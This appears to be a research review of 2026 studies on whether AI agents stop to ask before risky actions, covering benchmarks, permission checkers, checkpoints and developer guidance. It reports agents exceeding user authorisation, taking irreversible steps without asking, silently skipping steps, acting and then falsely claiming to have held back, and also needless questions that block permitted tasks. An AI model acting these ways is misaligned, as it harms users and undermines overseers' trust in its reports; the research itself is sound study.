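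The programmer Simon Willison asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claim that, in one test, auto mode stopped every attempt to hijack its agents with hidden instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks where the user's permission was deliberately ambiguous, and found that it missed some actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

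Some of the weaknesses are technical. The same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a separate file determines what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, shows the effects to a second model and undoes them if that model rejects them. In tests with harm hidden inside ordinary tools, harmful outcomes occurred in 7.8 per cent of tasks with Caper and at least 35.3 per cent with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1 per cent of otherwise identical harmless tasks. One of the six systems was auto mode, though the researchers ran it with another company's model as the checker.

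Other mistakes come from misreading what the user has allowed. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether automated checks change their verdict when the operation stays the same but the user's permission changes. A small version of the model Qwen3.5 judged both cases correctly in 4 of 24 pairs of test cases, and a larger version did so in 23.

A better model can therefore read the user's stated permission more accurately, but it can't read a preference the user has never expressed. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues suggest splitting the work between an automated monitor and a person. The monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and the person receives the unknown cases with a statement of what is missing. Such a monitor could stop the email assistant from permanently deleting a legal notice, since that is risky for almost anyone. But it might find no danger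 in either deleting or keeping photographs of a former partner, and the assistant would still have to ask the user or leave the photographs alone.

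## Do today's AI agents stop when they should?

Unless developers add a separate check, an AI agent decides for itself when to stop and ask. In tests from 2026, agents often went ahead when they should have stopped. The newest models did much better, but only when something they could see gave them a reason to stop.

### Why the tests use matched pairs

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks, one where the agent should act and one where it should stop, so that an agent that never does anything can't get a perfect score. In the first task, the agent has everything it needs. The second task is the same except for one change to the instruction, the tools or the simulated environment that gives the agent a reason to stop. For example, the first task might be to empty a folder of newsletters, and in the second the folder would also contain the lawsuit notice.

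An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. One that always acts fails the second task every time, and one that always stops fails the first, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability p gets both right with probability

p × (1 − p)

which is never more than 25 per cent.

The researchers ran 17 models on the benchmark's 263 pairs. These included OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, three Claude models, two Gemini models and six models with openly available weights, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

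| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should stop | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models were nearly tied, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at acting, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model of the 17 that was better at stopping. An agent's skill at a task barely predicted whether it would notice when not to do it. If anything, agents that completed the first task in a pair were slightly less likely to stop on the second. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by stopping more reliably, whereas newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at stopping.

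Agents were best at recognising that they lacked a tool they needed, getting 67 per cent of those pairs right on average, and worst at handling conflicting evidence, where they averaged 28 per cent. When the instruction was ambiguous, no model got more than 53.3 per cent of pairs right. AbstentionBench found a similar weakness in chatbots.

A language model generated the tasks, so some might be unfair, but three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and each judged at least 94 to be well designed.

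### Acting first and explaining afterwards

By Chow's rule, an agent should need more confidence to delete a file than to write a report, because a wrong deletion usually does more harm. Liu and colleagues found no sign that agents were more cautious about making changes. About half of their pairs involved a change, such as sending an email, and the rest involved only finding information. When agents should have stopped, they did so in 58.5 per cent of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8 per cent of the tasks that involved only information.

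Some failures were fairly harmless. In 17.8 per cent of all runs where an agent should have stopped, it left the critical step undone but didn't say it was stopping. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the user may think the job is finished. For example, an email assistant would fail if it left the lawsuit notice in the inbox without saying so, although the user would still have the notice.

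The agent went ahead in another 19.7 per cent of runs. In the remaining failures, 115 runs (2.6 per cent), it acted and then claimed to have held back. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in roughly a tenth of the tasks that asked for a change. An assistant that deleted the notice and then reported that it had kept all legal mail would do more harm than one that only deleted it, because the user would have no reason to look in the bin.

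Agents also acted before checking whether they could finish. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

On some tasks, the reason to stop came up only during the work, for instance when a tool returned a warning. In 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received that information and carried on, so giving agents more information wouldn't have prevented most of these mistakes.

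### Judging an action and taking it

A test that is cheaper to run shows a model a proposed action and asks whether to proceed. Pochampally used DelegationBench to examine how far these judgements can be trusted. The ten models tested were three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.6 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B and two GPT-OSS models.

A model can agree with people for bad reasons. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that checks for 15 phrases suggesting a missing fact and 14 words suggesting risk, and otherwise acts. It agreed with the human annotators in 69.1 per cent of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that a high score doesn't require understanding the situation. In 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important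 feature, such as whether the user could undo a deletion, the rule's decision changed in only 9 pairs, while the models responded to the change in 22 to 34. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators most often, at 73.4 per cent, yet raising the stakes never changed how often it acted.

The wording of the test also affects how often a model chooses to act. Pochampally asked the same questions in five equivalent formats, and the share of cases in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.8, the largest difference was 4.2 points.

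Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. They could ask the user a question at any time, but all ten did so less often than their judgements suggested. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements, but it ended only 4.2 per cent of the tasks with a question. The reason isn't clear, because the two tests differed in several ways. In the second, the models had to come up with the action themselves, and the tasks didn't mention permission. Still, a developer who tested an email assistant only by asking "Should you delete this notice?" could get a cautious answer and then release an assistant that deletes it.

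Pochampally's standard reply was a plain "yes", which sometimes wasn't enough when a model had asked for more than permission. The models then acted after 75 per cent of the questions that asked for both permission and a missing fact, 65 per cent of those that offered an alternative and 33 per cent of those about timing.

Disagreement among the three annotators limits how much we can conclude from these scores. When two of them agreed, the third agreed with them in only 74 to 80 per cent of scenarios, so the best model was almost as close to the annotators as they were to each other. Models were also stricter than the annotators about actions the user hadn't asked for. Every model was at least 78 percentage points less likely to take such an action than a requested one, while the share of annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81 to 53 per cent.

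### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can guess a person's preferences correctly and still misjudge what they have asked it to do. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list but also archives several threads and deletes some promotions, which she hadn't asked it to do, although she loses nothing important.

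The researchers collected 44 real cases in which agents overstepped their instructions and turned them into 286 simulated tasks. They ran four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. In 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something the user hadn't authorised. Across the combinations of model, effort and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5 per cent, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6 per cent, with GLM 5.3.

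The agents overstepped about as often when they finished the task as when they didn't. Extra reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, and REVOIR found much the same for decisions about asking. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of the work (23.5 per cent) than when malicious instructions were hidden in the material (17.6 per cent). Developers who focus on blocking attacks would therefore miss much of the problem.

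Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents chose when to ask. The simulated user answered every question and refused any proposal that went too far. Real users approve most requests, so asking might protect them less.

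Every task is based on a case where an agent had already overstepped, or on a variation of one, so the 19.2 per cent isn't an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use. The count also leaves out any unauthorised action that the researchers hadn't listed in advance.

### What the newest models notice

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with 36 earlier agents. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. There may be two reservations under that name, and the study varies how much the search reveals about the second. The table combines 16 tasks of this kind.

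| What the search shows | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| One match, and there is only one | 80% | 96–100% |
| First of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| First of two matches, with a note that there may be others | 79% | 3–14% |
| First of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Earlier agents often cancelled the reservation they had open, even though their search had returned two. The newest models always opened the second record and then never cancelled without asking. They almost always acted when there was only one match, so they weren't just more cautious overall.

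AI agents go ahead when nothing indicates a second match, and no improvement in the model can fix that. If a search for a reservation returns the same result whether there are one or two matches, the agent can't tell the two cases apart. It must either ask about every reservation or sometimes cancel the wrong one. The solution is a better search tool. In one test, a simulated shop had a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A search that also checked the customer's street let agents complete nearly as many tasks as before, provided the customer knew the address and gave it truthfully.

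More reasoning helped when there was something to look up. The model gpt-oss-120b opened the second record less than 10 per cent of the time at low effort and more than 90 per cent of the time at high effort. At high effort, it also acted on fewer than 5 per cent of requests with two matches. Extra effort may help agents investigate a visible discrepancy more than it helps them question their own reading of a request.

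These tasks were short, and the warning was usually a single line in a search result, so the newest models may do worse on long jobs with subtler signs. But the results suggest that the design of an email assistant's tools can matter as much as its model. If the assistant sees only senders and subject lines, the lawsuit notice may look like any other automated message, and the assistant would have to open it to learn that the user must keep messages about the case.

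### Complaints from real users

In a simulated test, the designers decide how often an agent has a reason to stop. Half of the tasks in AgentAbstain include such a reason, while an email assistant might handle thousands of messages before it receives one like the lawsuit notice. Researchers can use such tests to compare models and find particular mistakes, but not to measure how often those mistakes happen in ordinary use.

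In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes in real use by searching 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities with a language model. They found 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in ways the user hadn't expected. In 276 of these (4.2 per cent), an agent took a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking for confirmation. In 81 (1.2 per cent), it asked a needless question. A further 498 reports described agents doing work outside the task.

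Users therefore reported skipped questions more than three times as often as needless ones. The actual ratio may differ, since people may not bother to post about a small annoyance and may never discover that an agent skipped a question. Most of the posts also came from communities focused on coding or on running models at home. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the number of Reddit reports of a problem had almost no relation to the share of participants who had experienced it.

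The survey is more useful for judging how much harm each mistake does. Participants rated needless questions at 1.93 on a five-point scale of seriousness, among the lowest of 23 problems. They rated an agent's failure to ask as more serious and harder to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each problem, but their answers support penalizing a needless question much less than a wrong, irreversible action.

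### A checkpoint before each action

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that current tests encourage agents to press on. One database test, for example, looks only at the final table, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores the same as one that checked it. Instead of relying on the model's own caution, they propose a checkpoint, a piece of software that intercepts each action after the agent has chosen it and before it takes effect. The checkpoint looks for the three gaps they describe:

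1. **Missing details.** It checks that the agent has filled in every field the action requires.
2. **Unconfirmed facts.** It checks the current state of the system, trying up to five times, half a second apart.
3. **Missing authority.** For actions that the designers have marked as needing approval, a separate model reads the conversation and decides whether the user has clearly given it. That model can't see the agent's reasoning, which makes it harder for one malicious message to mislead both.

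The test used 144 simulated scenarios in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 of them, something was missing, so the agent should have stopped. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything, so the agent should have acted. The test compared the checkpoint with an agent that had no special guidance and with one whose instructions told it when to pause. The table shows three of the seven models.

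| Model | Safeguard | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| | Instructions | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| | Checkpoint | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 61.7% | 29.2% |
| | Instructions | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| | Checkpoint | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| | Instructions | 81.7% | 62.5% |
| | Checkpoint | 90.8% | 91.7% |

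With written instructions, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checkpoint blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of unsafe actions with every model, including GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the test favours the checkpoint, because the researchers built the unsafe scenarios around the same three gaps it checks for. There were also only 24 safe tasks, so each one changes the score by about 4 percentage points.

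Deleting the lawsuit notice would pass the first two checks, because the assistant has identified the message and can confirm that it is there. If the designers had marked permanent deletion as needing approval, the third check would make the assistant ask first, even if it were certain that it should delete the notice. No method based on the assistant's own confidence can do that. But the third check would also interrupt the user before every permanent deletion of a newsletter, unless the user had already approved those deletions.

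### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish rules on when their models should ask. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants its models to have, tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that finds wasteful software subscriptions, and says that a business would probably want to approve any cancellations. It also says that Claude Code must get approval before changing anything, but that is out of date, because an automated check now handles most of those decisions by default.

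OpenAI's equivalent rules for its models are in the Model Spec. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells models to identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, to ask "as appropriate" and to limit side effects. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the outside world.

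Both companies want models to make reasonable assumptions and let the models judge when to ask. Anthropic's wording focuses on whether the request is ambiguous, and OpenAI's on whether the action depends on an assumption. OpenAI's wording seems more useful for the lawsuit notice. "Delete automated mail" doesn't sound ambiguous, but deleting the notice depends on an assumption about what the user meant.

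A model can also act and tell the user what it assumed. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists stating assumptions among the guidelines in an earlier version of the Spec. This works if the user can still undo the action, but agents don't reliably tell the user. When Zhao and colleagues let 13 of the earlier agents reverse their actions, 12 went ahead in at least some runs despite a count of two matches. Eleven of those 12 mentioned the problem to the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

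More specific rules may work better. Pochampally gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite written policies that settled whether to act or ask, and the models decided correctly in at least 97 per cent of cases. All six mistakes were questions the policies didn't require, prompted by details such as a legal hold (an order to preserve documents for a court case). But an email assistant that made the same mistake would ask its user before deleting the lawsuit notice.
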